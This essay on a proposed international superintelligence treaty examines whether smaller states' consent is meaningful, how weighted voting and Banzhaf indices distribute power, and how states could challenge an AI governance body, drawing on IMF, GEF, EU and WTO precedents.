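The draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues also raises the question of force, because it allows military strikes, on grounds of self-defence, against AI hardware in states that never joined. If the right of self-defence covers these strikes, a state that signs because it fears one has no claim under Article 52, which applies only to unlawful force. Many lawyers would limit self-defence to an attack that has begun or is about to begin, which would rule out striking a half-built data centre. Still, the health ministry's government would be much more likely to sign to get the chips than out of fear of bombing.

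### Signing willingly and losing

Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) explains why a state might join an arrangement that makes it worse off. Some states have what he calls go-it-alone power, meaning they can create an arrangement without the others and thereby remove the status quo the others would have preferred. The losers then join because staying out has become worse than joining. Gruber argues that they stay because many of the winners would continue to benefit without them.

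Suppose a treaty between the leading AI powers would have these values, with a separate scale for each row:

| | No treaty | Treaty without the smaller states | Treaty with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller state | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| The leading powers | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The leading powers go ahead with the treaty even if the smaller states refuse, because they get 12 with it and 10 without it. A smaller state can then no longer keep the 10 it had before the treaty. It signs because it gets 6 by joining and 4 by staying out. Nobody has lied to its foreign minister or threatened her with force, and she can honestly advise her parliament to ratify, but the country is still 4 points worse off than before.

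If the leading powers would get only 8 by going ahead without the smaller states, their threat to do so would be a bluff, and the smaller states could refuse and keep their 10.

Gruber's main cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. He argues that Mexico sought a trade deal because the 1988 agreement between the United States and Canada put it at risk of losing trade and investment to Canada. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praises Gruber's insight into why states join such institutions but disagrees with his explanation of why there are so many.

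Barbados has faced something similar. For decades its exports entered the European Union on special terms, which the World Trade Organization allowed only until the end of 2007. The EU offered Caribbean countries a new agreement that required them to open their own markets too. Those that refused faced higher tariffs. Barbados and twelve others signed in October 2008. Guyana's president, Bharrat Jagdeo, held out for a few days and won a promise of a review every five years. Other countries' complaints had helped to end the old terms, and the Caribbean kept its free access to Europe, so this isn't a pure case of go-it-alone power. But Caribbean governments could no longer keep the old terms, which many of them would have preferred.

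### Excluding outsiders from the chip market

An AI treaty that denies chips to outsiders would fit Gruber's account closely. In a separate essay on countries that stay out, MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, argues that remaining outside the agreement "should be economically costly." Members could also ban imports of outsiders' AI services and restrict their supply of raw materials. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every state to join a coalition led by the United States and China, "even if some are reluctant".

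MIRI also proposes inducements, including technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries and the use of members' computing clusters for beneficial work. These make a state's choice freer because they offer it something it did not have, whereas the chip ban takes away something it could previously buy. In the example, a country that joined to get help with its hospitals would be choosing something better than 10, while one that joined to keep its existing supply would be limiting its losses.

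A defender of the treaty could object that the world without it is worth less than 10, because an unregulated race might end in disaster. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Suppose the treaty would remove this danger entirely. If we count extinction as 0, the world without the treaty is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9, which is still better than 6. But extinction is surely much worse than a bad trade deal. If we count it as −100, the world without the treaty is worth 9 − 10, or −1, and the smaller state gains from the treaty even if it stays outside.

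So someone who takes the danger seriously can reasonably deny that the treaty would make smaller states worse off. This argument supports the ban on superintelligence more than it supports the council that would run it. If the leading powers could have offered an equally safe treaty worth 8 to each smaller state, a smaller state's signature on one worth 6 doesn't show that it accepted getting 2 less.

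### A contract can create a master

Suppose the terms are good and Barbados would sign even if it would lose nothing it has now by refusing. Republican philosophers would still deny that its consent is enough to make the treaty legitimate. Pettit holds that freely entering a relationship does not make a party free within it.

In the seventeenth century, for example, many poor English, Scottish and Irish labourers went to Barbados under indentures, contracts that bound them to work there for several years. Some had been transported against their will, but others had signed freely in return for their passage. Once they arrived, a planter could punish them or sell the rest of their term. Signing freely before they left gave them no control over him. Their position was still much better than that of the Africans whom planters enslaved for life, partly because an indenture ended.

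An AI treaty becomes more like an indenture if the stronger party can rewrite it. Under the Vienna Convention, unless a treaty provides otherwise, all parties may take part in negotiating an amendment, and it binds only those that accept it. But the draft superintelligence treaty lets its two-member Council change the terms for everyone, so a state that signed would be agreeing in advance to rules it had not seen.

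A cautious government might try to sign with a reservation, a statement that exempts it from one provision. But if a treaty founds an international organisation, the organisation's competent body must normally approve any reservation, and here that body would presumably be the Council.

States sometimes agree in advance to accept decisions they may oppose. Members of the European Union obey many laws they voted against. They also have votes, a court and a right to leave, which Britain used in 2020 at considerable cost but without surrendering its data centres. These protections explain much better than the original signature why membership is tolerable.

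### Who consents when a government signs?

In *The Legitimacy of the International Legal System*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that state consent cannot make international law as a whole legitimate, because weak states often have little choice but to agree and many governments do not represent the people they sign for. He would instead judge the system by how just it is, above all by how well it protects basic human rights. He also wants the system to be more democratic, but he does not think majority votes among states would make it so.

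Under the Vienna Convention, a government's power to bind its country to a treaty depends little on whom the government represents. Article 7 lets a head of state, head of government or foreign minister act for the country without showing any special authority. If signing the treaty broke the country's own law, the country can escape the treaty on that ground only if the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A junta's foreign minister can therefore bind the elected government that follows.

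In 1903 Panama's representative in Washington was Philippe Bunau-Varilla, a French engineer with an interest in the canal project. Two weeks after Panama became independent, he signed a treaty that gave the United States control of a zone around the future canal "in perpetuity". Delegates from Panama arrived a few hours after he signed. Their government ratified the treaty anyway, because it depended on American protection against Colombia. Panama spent decades trying to change the terms and succeeded in 1977.

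Unlike consent alone, Buchanan's standard would explain what was wrong with that treaty. But if justice replaced consent completely, a great power could ignore a smaller state's refusal by claiming that its own rules were just. The legal scholar Samantha Besson defends a more limited role for consent. In *Law Beyond the State*, she agrees that consent makes international law neither valid nor legitimate, but looks for a democratic reason to require it. In *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016), she finds that reason in reasonable disagreement among democratic states. If Barbadians and Americans can reasonably disagree about how to regulate AI, neither people should simply impose its answer on the other. Because the argument relies on states being democratic, it supports Barbados's right to refuse more than a junta's.

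### What a signature can show

Consent is still useful evidence. A government usually knows its country's needs better than foreign officials do, and its signature suggests that it prefers the treaty to the alternative it faces. How much we learn from the signature depends on that alternative. Smaller states' signatures on the UN Charter in 1945 suggest that they preferred it to the world they already had. In the chip example, the signature shows only that 6 is better than 4.

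A refusal is also informative, especially when the country loses a lot by refusing. If a country gave up its chip supply to stay out of the treaty, the drafters would have good reason to reconsider the terms.

### Benefiting from other states' restraint

Some duties may not depend on consent. The principle of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls developed, holds that people who benefit from others' restraint in a cooperative scheme owe them similar restraint in return. If the United States and China stopped training more dangerous AI systems, Barbados would be safer whether or not it had signed a treaty. It would then be unfair for Barbados to rent land to a laboratory that had moved there to continue training them.

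In a well-known objection, Robert Nozick imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing records and telling stories. Someone who has enjoyed listening does not have to give up a day when his turn comes, because he never asked for the broadcasts. The objection is convincing for entertainment, but less so for protection from catastrophe, which hardly anyone could reasonably prefer to do without.

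However, the principle of fair play requires states that benefit from a scheme to bear only a fair share of its burdens, and Rawls applied it only to just schemes. It can support a duty not to host dangerous training and to let inspectors verify this. The draft treaty even favours smaller states in one respect, because only Council members pay for the regular budget. But benefiting from American and Chinese restraint doesn't oblige Barbados to accept every amendment the two governments later agree on.

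### When refusal is wrong

The political philosopher Estlund offers a more ambitious reply. Everyone agrees that consent given at gunpoint is null, but in Estlund's *Normative consent and authority*, a refusal can be null too. If someone wrongly refuses to accept an authority, he is under it just as if he had agreed, which Estlund calls normative consent. Koltonski's *Normative Consent and Authority* (2013) explains that, on this view, someone has a duty to obey if she would be obliged to accept that duty when given the chance.

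In Estlund's example, a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded after a plane crash, and he says that he never agreed to take orders from her. He is still bound to obey because he ought to have agreed, even if she had no time to ask. Estlund thinks the obligation depends on whether refusing to agree would have been wrong.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that if anyone builds superhuman AI using present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. If so, a state that insisted on a right to build such a system would be acting wrongly, and its refusal of a ban might well be null. Even a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could be enough to make the refusal null, particularly if the state has no frontier developer and so gives up little.

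Edmundson (2011) argues that consent theories do not share enough of ordinary consent's virtues to justify political obligation. Normative consent binds even people who have said no, so it does not give them the choice that real consent does.

Even if the doctrine is sound, it justifies only the authority the emergency requires. The flight attendant can tell passengers to carry stretchers, but not to carry her luggage or to obey her for the next ten years. By the same reasoning, smaller states might have a duty to accept limits on training and the inspections needed to make them work. But they would have no duty to let two governments alone decide how the treaty changes, unless nothing less would prevent the disaster. Refusing an unfair treaty would also be less blameworthy if a fairer one would work equally well and the great powers were blocking it.

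Normative consent applies to great powers too. If the danger is real, an American or Chinese refusal to admit inspectors would also be null, but Barbados could not make either government act as if it had consented. In practice, the doctrine would mostly bind states that others could already force to obey. A state with a duty to obey can still be dominated, just as a passenger who rightly obeys a flight attendant has no control over the attendant's orders.

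### Terms that would make consent count for more

A decent alternative to joining would help most. The superintelligence treaty proposal already suggests one for Taiwan, whose diplomatic status would complicate membership. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows that treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. The proposal would encourage Taiwan to take the same approach to the superintelligence treaty.

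Other states could have the same choice. The health ministry's country might accept the training limits and inspections, and keep its right to buy chips, without accepting the Council's power to amend the treaty. The Council would lose some control, but with little loss of safety. In the example, staying outside on these terms might be worth 7 instead of 4, so the leading powers would have to make membership worth more than 7 to get states to sign.

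The treaty could make this option hard to withdraw. Under Articles 36 and 37 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty can give a right to outside states, and if the parties intended that right to be irrevocable, they cannot revoke it without those states' consent. The treaty could grant a right to buy up to 1,000 chips a year under inspection in this way. A great power might still break its promise, but it could not claim to have changed the rule lawfully.

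An expiry date would stop one government's signature from binding a country for generations. The draft treaty has unlimited duration, which is common in arms control. After the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, the nuclear states no longer faced a vote on renewal. Even if the AI ban continued, a smaller state's acceptance of the Council's authority could expire unless its parliament voted to renew it. That vote would also let an elected government reconsider what a junta had signed, but it would be a real choice only if a country that voted no could keep buying chips.

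Smaller states could get better terms by bargaining together. One state's refusal barely changes what the leading powers gain, but if all the smaller states refused together, the leading powers would get 12 instead of 15. The leading powers should therefore accept any terms that leave them with more than 12. If making membership worth 8 to each smaller state reduced the leading powers' gain to 13, they would still do better to agree than to face a joint refusal.

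The smaller states would have some bargaining power if they jointly withheld their signatures. MIRI points out that even a harmless country outside the treaty needs costly monitoring, and that members could hide forbidden research on outsiders' territory. But the leading powers could try to break up the group by offering early signatories special terms, such as a membership worth 9. The states would therefore need to agree beforehand that none would sign until all had accepted the text. Even then, they would probably not get back to 10 unless the group included countries whose equipment the leading powers could not do without.

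## Would weighted voting give smaller states real power?

If smaller states bargained as a group over an AI treaty, they would probably start by asking for votes on its council. The United States and China would be very unlikely to accept one vote per state, since Barbados's vote would then count as much as either of theirs. The usual compromise is weighted voting, in which members cast unequal numbers of votes based, for example, on contribution or population. This can give smaller states real power, but a state can also hold a sizable share of the votes and never affect a decision.

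From 1958 until the European Economic Community enlarged in 1973, Luxembourg had almost 6 per cent of the votes in its Council but no influence over the result when a law proposed by the European Commission was decided by majority. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Such a law needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other votes in favour came to exactly 11. That was impossible because the other five states all had even numbers of votes.

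### Counting the votes that matter

Voting power is how often a member's vote decides the outcome. The most common measure is the Banzhaf index. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used it in 1965 to show that three of the six members of a county board in New York State had no power at all. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose had worked out the same idea in 1946. The calculation has three steps:

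1. List the winning coalitions, which are all the groups of members with enough votes to pass a proposal.
2. In each one, mark every member whose departure would turn the win into a loss. These members are critical.
3. Count each member's marks and divide by the total for all members.

Suppose an AI council has five members. A has 40 votes, B has 35, C and D have 10 each, and E has 5. A and B could stand for the United States and China, C and D for two middle powers, and E for Barbados, though any real formula would give Barbados a smaller share. If a proposal needs 51 votes, fourteen coalitions can pass it.

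| Winning coalitions | Critical members |
|---|---|
| AB, ABC, ABD, ABE | A and B |
| ABCE, ABDE, ACDE | A |
| ACD | A, C and D |
| ACE | A, C and E |
| ADE | A, D and E |
| BCD, BCDE | B, C and D |
| ABCD, ABCDE | Nobody |

The coalition ACE, for example, has 55 votes. It would have 15 without A, 45 without C and 50 without E, so all three are critical. ABE has 80 votes and would still have 75 without E, so E is not critical there. Over the whole table, A is critical ten times, B six times, C and D four times each, and E twice. E therefore has 2 of the 26 critical positions, which gives it 7.7 per cent of the power.

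If the threshold is 85, only six coalitions win: ABC, ABD, ABCD, ABCE, ABDE and ABCDE. A and B are critical in all six, so each holds a veto. C is critical in ABC and ABCE, and D in ABD and ABDE. E is never critical, because A and B together have 75 votes and E adds only five of the ten they still need. Once C or D joins them, the coalition wins with or without E.

The council could instead require both 51 votes and a majority of members, three of the five. A and B could then no longer win by themselves, so the third member of ABC, ABD or ABE would be critical. A would be critical in nine winning coalitions, B, C and D in five each, and E in three.

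| Percentage of | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 40 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Power, threshold 51 | 38.5 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| Power, threshold 85 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Power, threshold 51 and three members | 33.3 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |

A smaller state negotiating such a treaty should therefore pay at least as much attention to the threshold as to its number of votes. At a threshold of 85, E would still be powerless with nine votes instead of five. If the threshold fell to 80, E's five votes would be enough to complete a coalition with A and B, and E would have the same power as C or D.

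The index measures each member's share of power but not how often the council can act, which also matters for domination. Suppose the council votes on suspending the AI model in E's hospitals. The other four members can vote in sixteen ways. At a threshold of 51, the suspension passes in eight of them if E votes for it and in six if E votes against. At 85, it passes in three of the sixteen whichever way E votes. The higher threshold therefore makes a suspension less likely but removes E's influence over it. E would then depend mainly on A or B to vote against it.

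### The International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, has used weighted voting since the 1940s. Each of its 191 members pays in a sum called a quota, which determines most of its votes. The IMF's quota formula weights the size of a country's economy at 50 per cent, its openness at 30, its variability at 15 and its reserves at 5. Every member also receives the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5.5 per cent of the total. In 2012, according to the IMF, Tuvalu had 755 votes, nearly all of them basic, and the United States had 421,961.

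Most everyday decisions, including loans, need half of the votes, while major ones need 85 per cent of the total. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so the other 190 members together can't reach 85 per cent without it. The economist Dennis Leech calculated Banzhaf indices for the 1999 membership and found that the United States had considerably more power over ordinary decisions than its share of the votes implied, but little more than a veto over major ones.

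The United States has deliberately kept this veto over major decisions while letting its voting share fall over time, partly to make room for new members, according to Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). At the World Bank, the IMF's sister institution, members raised the threshold for amending the charter from 80 to 85 per cent in 1989, as the American share fell below 20 per cent.

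China has the strongest complaint about the weights. Its economy grew from 3.6 per cent of world output in 2000 to 17.7 per cent in 2024, but it has only about 6 per cent of the IMF's votes. Researchers at Boston University calculated that if the IMF applied its own formula to all its quotas, China's share would rise to 13.84 per cent and the American share would fall to 13.99 per cent, too low for a veto. According to The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply*, American and other Western officials have slowed changes that would favour China, arguing that members do not agree on them and that China lacks transparency.

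Changing voting weights at the IMF also requires American consent. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to give more weight to emerging economies such as Brazil, China and Mexico. The package needed acceptance by three-fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the votes. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) reports that the package was still waiting for the United States in March 2014. It took effect only in January 2016, after Congress approved it.

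A newer agreement has run into the same problem, although it would barely change relative shares. In December 2023 governors with 92.86 per cent of the votes supported a 50 per cent increase in quotas (IMF 2023). Members with 85 per cent of the quotas must then formally consent. By 29 October 2025, 132 members had done so, but the IMF calculated that they held only 72.78 per cent. The United States holds about 17.4 per cent, so without its consent the total cannot exceed about 82.6 per cent. The US Treasury supports the increase, but Lawder reports that a spending bill passed in March 2026 left it out. In May the IMF moved the deadline to 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026), and in October its ministerial committee was still asking members to speed up.

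An AI agency with the same rules would give the American Congress similar control over changes to the agency's powers or budget. Giving China more votes would not help Barbados much either. The finance ministers of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and China, asked for weights that better reflect economic output and purchasing power. TRT World's *BRICS finance ministers make unified proposal for IMF reforms* reports that they also wanted to protect the poorest members' shares, which would at least keep Tuvalu's share from falling. But in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created, China has 26.4 per cent of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs three-quarters.

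### Counting states as well as votes

A body can require two majorities instead of relying on one set of weights. In the Council of the European Union, most laws need the support of 55 per cent of the member states, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Malta has about 0.1 per cent of the population, so it hardly affects the population count, but it is one of 27 in the count of states. Germany, France and Italy together have more than 40 per cent of the population, which would let them block almost anything, so the rules require at least four states for a blocking minority based on population.

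Luxembourg had benefited from a similar rule before 1973. On measures the Commission had not proposed, the required 12 votes had to come from at least four of the six members. The three largest members had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth, which could be Luxembourg.

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which mainly pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, is a closer model for AI because it has to balance the states that pay against those that need help. Under the *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), its Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, any Council member can require a formal vote. A proposal then needs support from 60 per cent of the participating states, and the states in favour must also have given 60 per cent of total contributions, so neither donors nor recipients can pass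 a proposal without support from the other group.

If the votes in the five-member AI council represented contributions, a decision under the GEF's rule would require 60 votes and the support of three members. Counted the same way, A would have 33.3 per cent of the power, B 25, C and D 16.7 each, and E 8.3. E would have slightly less power than under a threshold of 51 votes with a majority of members, but much more than under a threshold of 85.

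Requiring two majorities works best when no state dominates the weighted count. Germany, the EU's largest member, has less than a fifth of the bloc's population. If one state held 75 per cent of the weighted vote in an AI council, it could block everything under either of these rules, and smaller states would only have gained the ability to block it too. That would still be worth having in a vote to suspend a hospital's model, but it would be less useful in a vote to restore one, because the large state could block the restoration.

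### Penrose's square root

Penrose instead wanted to give every person in the world the same influence. He imagined an assembly in which each delegate votes as a majority of their country's people wish, and asked how much voting power each country should have.

One person's vote decides her country's position only if everyone else splits evenly. Suppose people vote yes or no independently, each with probability one half. In a country of three people, the other two split evenly in two of the four cases, so her chance of deciding is 1/2. In a country of five, the other four split evenly in 6 of 16 cases, so her chance is 37.5 per cent. For a large population N, the chance is close to √(2/(πN)), which is inversely proportional to the square root of the population.

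A citizen's influence on the world assembly is the chance that her vote decides her country's position, multiplied by the chance that her country's vote decides the outcome. To make this influence equal everywhere, Penrose's rule sets a country's voting power in proportion to the square root of its population. If everyone voted, a Barbadian would have a chance of about 1 in 660 of deciding her country's position, and an American about 1 in 23,000. The United States has roughly 1,200 times as many people as Barbados, but under Penrose's rule it would have only about 35 times as much voting power.

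In 2007 Poland campaigned unsuccessfully for EU votes to be weighted by the square root of each member's population, under the slogan "the square root or death". Square-root voting also needs a suitable threshold for passing decisions, because a state's share of the votes can differ greatly from its power. Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski calculated that a threshold of about 62 per cent would make each EU member's power nearly proportional to its votes.

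People in the same country share newspapers, parties and interests, so they tend to vote alike. This weakens the argument for square-root weights, which assumes that each person votes independently, as if by tossing a coin. In 2004, Andrew Gelman and colleagues studied American and European elections and found that large electorates produce close results far less reliably than the coin model predicts. If citizens of each country mostly agree with one another, there is a better case for weights proportional to population. The argument also fails for countries without free elections, because their citizens have no influence for the rule to equalise. Square-root weights may still be a sensible compromise between one vote per state and one vote per person, but the mathematics doesn't prove that they are fair.

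### What should the weights measure?

Any choice of weights favours some states, and for AI the candidates point in very different directions.

| Basis for votes | Main winners | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Population | India and China | Small states almost vanish |
| Square root of population | Smaller states, compared with population weights | The largest states may refuse |
| Compute | The United States, then China | It rewards states for building more |
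| Contributions | Rich states willing to pay | Control may be cheap to buy |
| Exposure to risk | It depends on the risk | States can exaggerate |

The case for weighting votes by compute is that no agreement can work without the states that have it. But if the United States had votes in proportion to its share of large-cluster computing power, roughly three-quarters, it would win every simple-majority decision alone, and its Banzhaf index would be 100 per cent. Such weights would also give governments a reason to build more data centres, since that would be the way to gain influence over a body meant to restrain AI.

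Basing votes on contributions has worked tolerably well for institutions that mostly spend money, such as the GEF, and Intelsat's votes followed investment and later use. An AI agency would mostly make rules, and its budget might resemble the IAEA's regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. If votes followed contributions, a government could pay half of that for less than the cost of one large data centre and gain control over an industry worth far more. Contributions should therefore be a duty of membership and determine at most a small part of each state's voting weight.

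Exposure to risk is in principle the most appealing basis for weighting votes, but it is the hardest to measure. If the risk is extinction, everyone is exposed, and population would be the natural measure. If it is cyberattack, countries with more services online are more exposed. If it is losing access to a foreign model, Barbados is more exposed than the United States, which can build its own. Governments would choose the measure that suited them, and experts could not easily correct them, because nobody knows how large the main risks are.

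Identifying the states most exposed to a particular decision is easier than ranking 193 states by exposure in general. If the council votes on Barbados's hospitals, Barbados has the most to lose. So exposure is better used to decide whose agreement a particular measure needs than to set permanent voting weights. For general decisions, the best choice seems to be requiring two majorities, one of states and one weighted by a mix of population and compute, with a cap on any one state's share. The United States and China would still hold most of the weighted vote, which they would probably insist on, but they could not pass anything without a majority of states.

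### Alliances, agendas and payments

The Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely, so critics object that it is a poor guide to how real governments vote. For example, Canada votes with the United States more often than Russia does. The critics are right, but we can partly correct for this by redoing the count for the alliances that seem most likely or most dangerous.

Smaller states have the most to fear from an agreement between A and B. If the two always vote together, their 75 votes win every decision at a threshold of 51, and C, D and E have no power. At a threshold of 85, A and B need C or D, and E still has no power. If the council requires 51 votes and three members, A and B need any one of C, D and E. Each of the three is then critical only when the other two refuse, but E has as much power as C or D. Lovett and Pettit want protection to hold even when the powerful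 turn hostile, and by that standard the rule that counts members is the best of the three rules for E.

This protection isn't very strong, because A and B need only one of the three smaller members and could offer it something in return for its vote. Governments do make such payments. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent on average while it held an elected seat on the Security Council. Payments at least show that a vote is worth something, since nobody would pay E for its vote at a threshold of 85. But the state that takes the money may help to suspend another state's hospitals. A council could make buying votes more expensive by requiring two of the three smaller members to agree.

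Under the GEF's rules of procedure (2024), members vote by roll call, and the record shows how they voted on behalf of each state. This lets citizens see what their government did, but it also lets a great power see whom to reward or punish. Barbados's foreign minister might vote more freely by secret ballot. Secrecy seems better for choosing a director, but a country whose models may be suspended should know who voted to suspend them.

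A state's vote also does little for a proposal that never reaches the council. In the EU, the Council generally can't pass a law unless the Commission has proposed it, and must be unanimous to amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes. The GEF shares control of the agenda more widely. Its chief executive drafts the agenda with an elected co-chair, who comes from a recipient country one year and a non-recipient country the next. Any GEF Council member can add an item to a regular meeting with 14 days' notice. A formal vote normally has to wait until the meeting after members receive the written motion, which gives a small delegation time to consult its capital and find allies. An AI council could copy the GEF's rules for ordinary decisions, but it would need a faster process for emergencies.

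Some countries have influence outside formal voting. By custom, a European has always led the IMF and an American the World Bank. Ekeghe (2026), in *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF’s Leadership Selection Process*, reports that the IMF's ministerial committee agreed in April that selection should be "open, inclusive, merit-based, and transparent", but this principle does not by itself end the custom. The Congressional Research Service cites several studies suggesting that American allies tend to get more favourable programmes from the international lenders than other countries. No voting rule would remove such influence from an AI agency, but publishing the criteria for its decisions would make the influence easier to notice.

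### States that always lose

Suppose E's interests on AI permanently differ from everyone else's, perhaps because it is the only member without its own computing clusters. It may then lose every vote that matters to it, even though the index gives it 11.1 per cent of the power. The index assumes that the members can split in any way, with E on either side, which is false if E is always in the minority.

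Pettit later proposed testing whether people who lose a decision can regard the result as tough luck rather than the work of a will hostile to them. Canada could reasonably take that view if it lost one vote in an AI council and won the next, but a state that lost every time could not. More votes would hardly help that state unless it had enough to block decisions. It therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on winning, such as an appeal to someone independent after the vote or limits on what the majority can decide.

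The IMF already has reserved matters of this kind. No majority can change a member's quota without its consent, and every member must agree before that rule or the right to withdraw can be removed. Tuvalu can therefore veto these changes although it has hardly any votes. An AI treaty could likewise require unanimity to restrict withdrawal or to extend the council's powers beyond its original purpose. It could also require a state's consent before the council took patients' records out of the country.

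The list of decisions that a single member can veto should be short. If Barbados could veto limits on dangerous training, so could every other member, and one of them might want to host a developer that the limits would stop. Suspending a hospital's model is a harder case, because the model could be dangerous. A full veto for the affected state would go too far, but the treaty could allow a suspension only if the council found a specific danger and a majority of the members without frontier developers agreed.

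### Sharing a seat

Nearly 200 governments can't all sit on a council that has to act quickly, so most smaller states would share a seat. The Global Environment Facility's Council has 32 seats: 16 for groups of developing countries, 14 for developed ones and two for central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Sharing a seat can increase a small state's power, but the effect depends on who makes the group's decisions.

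Suppose C, D and E share one seat with their combined 25 votes and decide by majority how to cast them. If all votes are again equally likely, a threshold of 51 makes the shared seat decisive whenever A and B disagree, which is half the time. Within the group, E is decisive whenever C and D disagree, also half the time. E therefore decides the outcome 25 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent when it voted alone. At a threshold of 85, E's chance of being decisive rises from zero to 12.5 per cent. The chances for C and D do not change at either threshold.

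This works because E has an equal vote inside the group. At the IMF, Barbados shares a seat with Canada, Ireland and other Caribbean countries. Canada has well over half of the group's votes, and their director must cast all the votes the same way. Canada may listen to its Caribbean partners, but they can't outvote it. A seat shared only by Caribbean states would have far fewer votes, though their governments would control it.

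The Global Environment Facility (GEF) lets a Council member cast the votes of each country in its group separately. A government's vote is then never used against its wishes, but the group gives up the extra power that comes from voting together. A Caribbean group's representative on an AI council could cast the group's votes together on most matters and let a country vote separately when the council proposed to act against that country.

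## How could a smaller state challenge an international AI body?

A state that keeps losing votes on an AI council could still protect itself if it could appeal to an independent body with the power to change the council's decisions. Several international bodies already let smaller states, or people in them, bring similar challenges. Most of these procedures are slow, and the winners have often struggled to obtain what they were awarded.

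### Authors and editors

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, compares democratic citizens to a newspaper's authors and editors. Citizens act as authors when they vote, because elections push politicians to look for policies that serve the common interest. But elections can also produce policies that serve only a majority, or a few insiders. To catch these, citizens also need to act as editors, which means being able to object to a particular decision and have someone impartial judge whether the reasons for it are good enough.

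He uses "false negative" for a good policy that nobody adopts and "false positive" for a policy that passes even though it serves only a faction. Suppose a large majority of an AI council voted that hospitals may use only models tested at two laboratories, both owned by companies in the leading states. Giving Barbados more votes would not have stopped this false positive, but a successful challenge could.

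An agency that expected appeals would have a reason to avoid decisions it could not defend, just as writers leave out what they expect an editor to cut. One state's victory could therefore protect others that never bring a case. However, Pettit (2024) treats contestation as one of three kinds of popular control, alongside constitutional limits on government and the selection of officials.

Pettit is optimistic about contestation between states because there are fewer governments than citizens, and governments have more means of insisting on it. He thinks it requires agreement on which considerations count, openness about decisions, and judges whom all sides trust. But he claims only that these conditions are achievable in an institution that no country or group of countries dominates. An appeal could improve a reasonably balanced AI agency, but it would do much less under the draft superintelligence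 treaty, where two governments could rewrite the rules of appeal.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) ask when such an institution has a right to rule. They argue that it should have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustices, do more good than any feasible alternative, and keep to its own procedures and aims. Outsiders often can't tell whether it does these things, because insiders have the information. The institution must therefore justify its important policies in public and let outsiders question them. If it keeps refusing to release the information they need, outsiders may presume that it is illegitimate.

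Buchanan and Keohane add that an institution can be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank has long answered to its biggest donors, but that does not ensure that it considers the people its projects affect. So outsiders must be able to contest whether an institution met its standards, what those standards are, and whom it answers to.

### Five things to look for

These arguments suggest five features of a worthwhile challenge:

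1. **Standing.** The state, or the people affected, can bring a case without anyone's permission. Pettit's editors could do little if the authors chose which articles they saw.
2. **Information.** The challenger learns the reasons for the decision and enough of the evidence to answer them.
3. **An independent reviewer.** The people who decide the case did not make the original decision and do not owe their jobs to those who did.
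4. **Suspension.** The decision does not take effect, or something softens it, until the reviewer rules.
5. **A remedy.** The ruling changes what happens even if a powerful state dislikes it.

Suspending a decision while a state challenges it matters because winning late is of little use to a hospital that has already lost its AI model. This idea does not come directly from Pettit or from Buchanan and Keohane.

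### Antigua against the United States

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, licensed online casinos to make its economy less dependent on tourism. American laws stopped those casinos from taking bets from Americans. In 2003 Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that these laws broke an American promise to open the country's market in recreational services. The American government said it had never meant to include gambling in that promise. Antigua won in 2005. The WTO's judges accepted that a state may restrict gambling to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied its restrictions equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races.

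Instead of opening its market, the United States began negotiating with other WTO members to withdraw the promise, as ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* describes. Antigua asked to impose $3.443 billion a year in trade sanctions, and in December 2007 the arbitrators allowed it $21 million. The Office of the US Trade Representative noted that the amount Antigua requested was more than three times the size of its economy.

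Restricting imports of American services would mainly have hurt Antigua, so the arbitrators let it stop protecting American copyrights, patents and trademarks instead. WTO members gave final permission in January 2013, and Intellectual Property Watch (2013) reports that Antigua rejected the American description of this as piracy. But Antigua hesitated to use the permission. It depends on American tourists and investors, and selling unlicensed American films might have cost it more than $21 million a year. According to Intellectual Property Watch (2017), Antigua put its accumulated claim at about $200 million by 2017, and the United States had offered about $2 million. The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, lists it as pending.

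Antigua had standing, information and neutral judges, which is far more than foreign users of Fable 5 had in June 2026. It lacked a usable remedy, because a right to retaliate helps a country only as far as it can hurt the other side without hurting itself too much. The United States has since weakened the WTO's appeals process as well, by blocking appointments to the appeals body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A state that loses at an earlier stage can now appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

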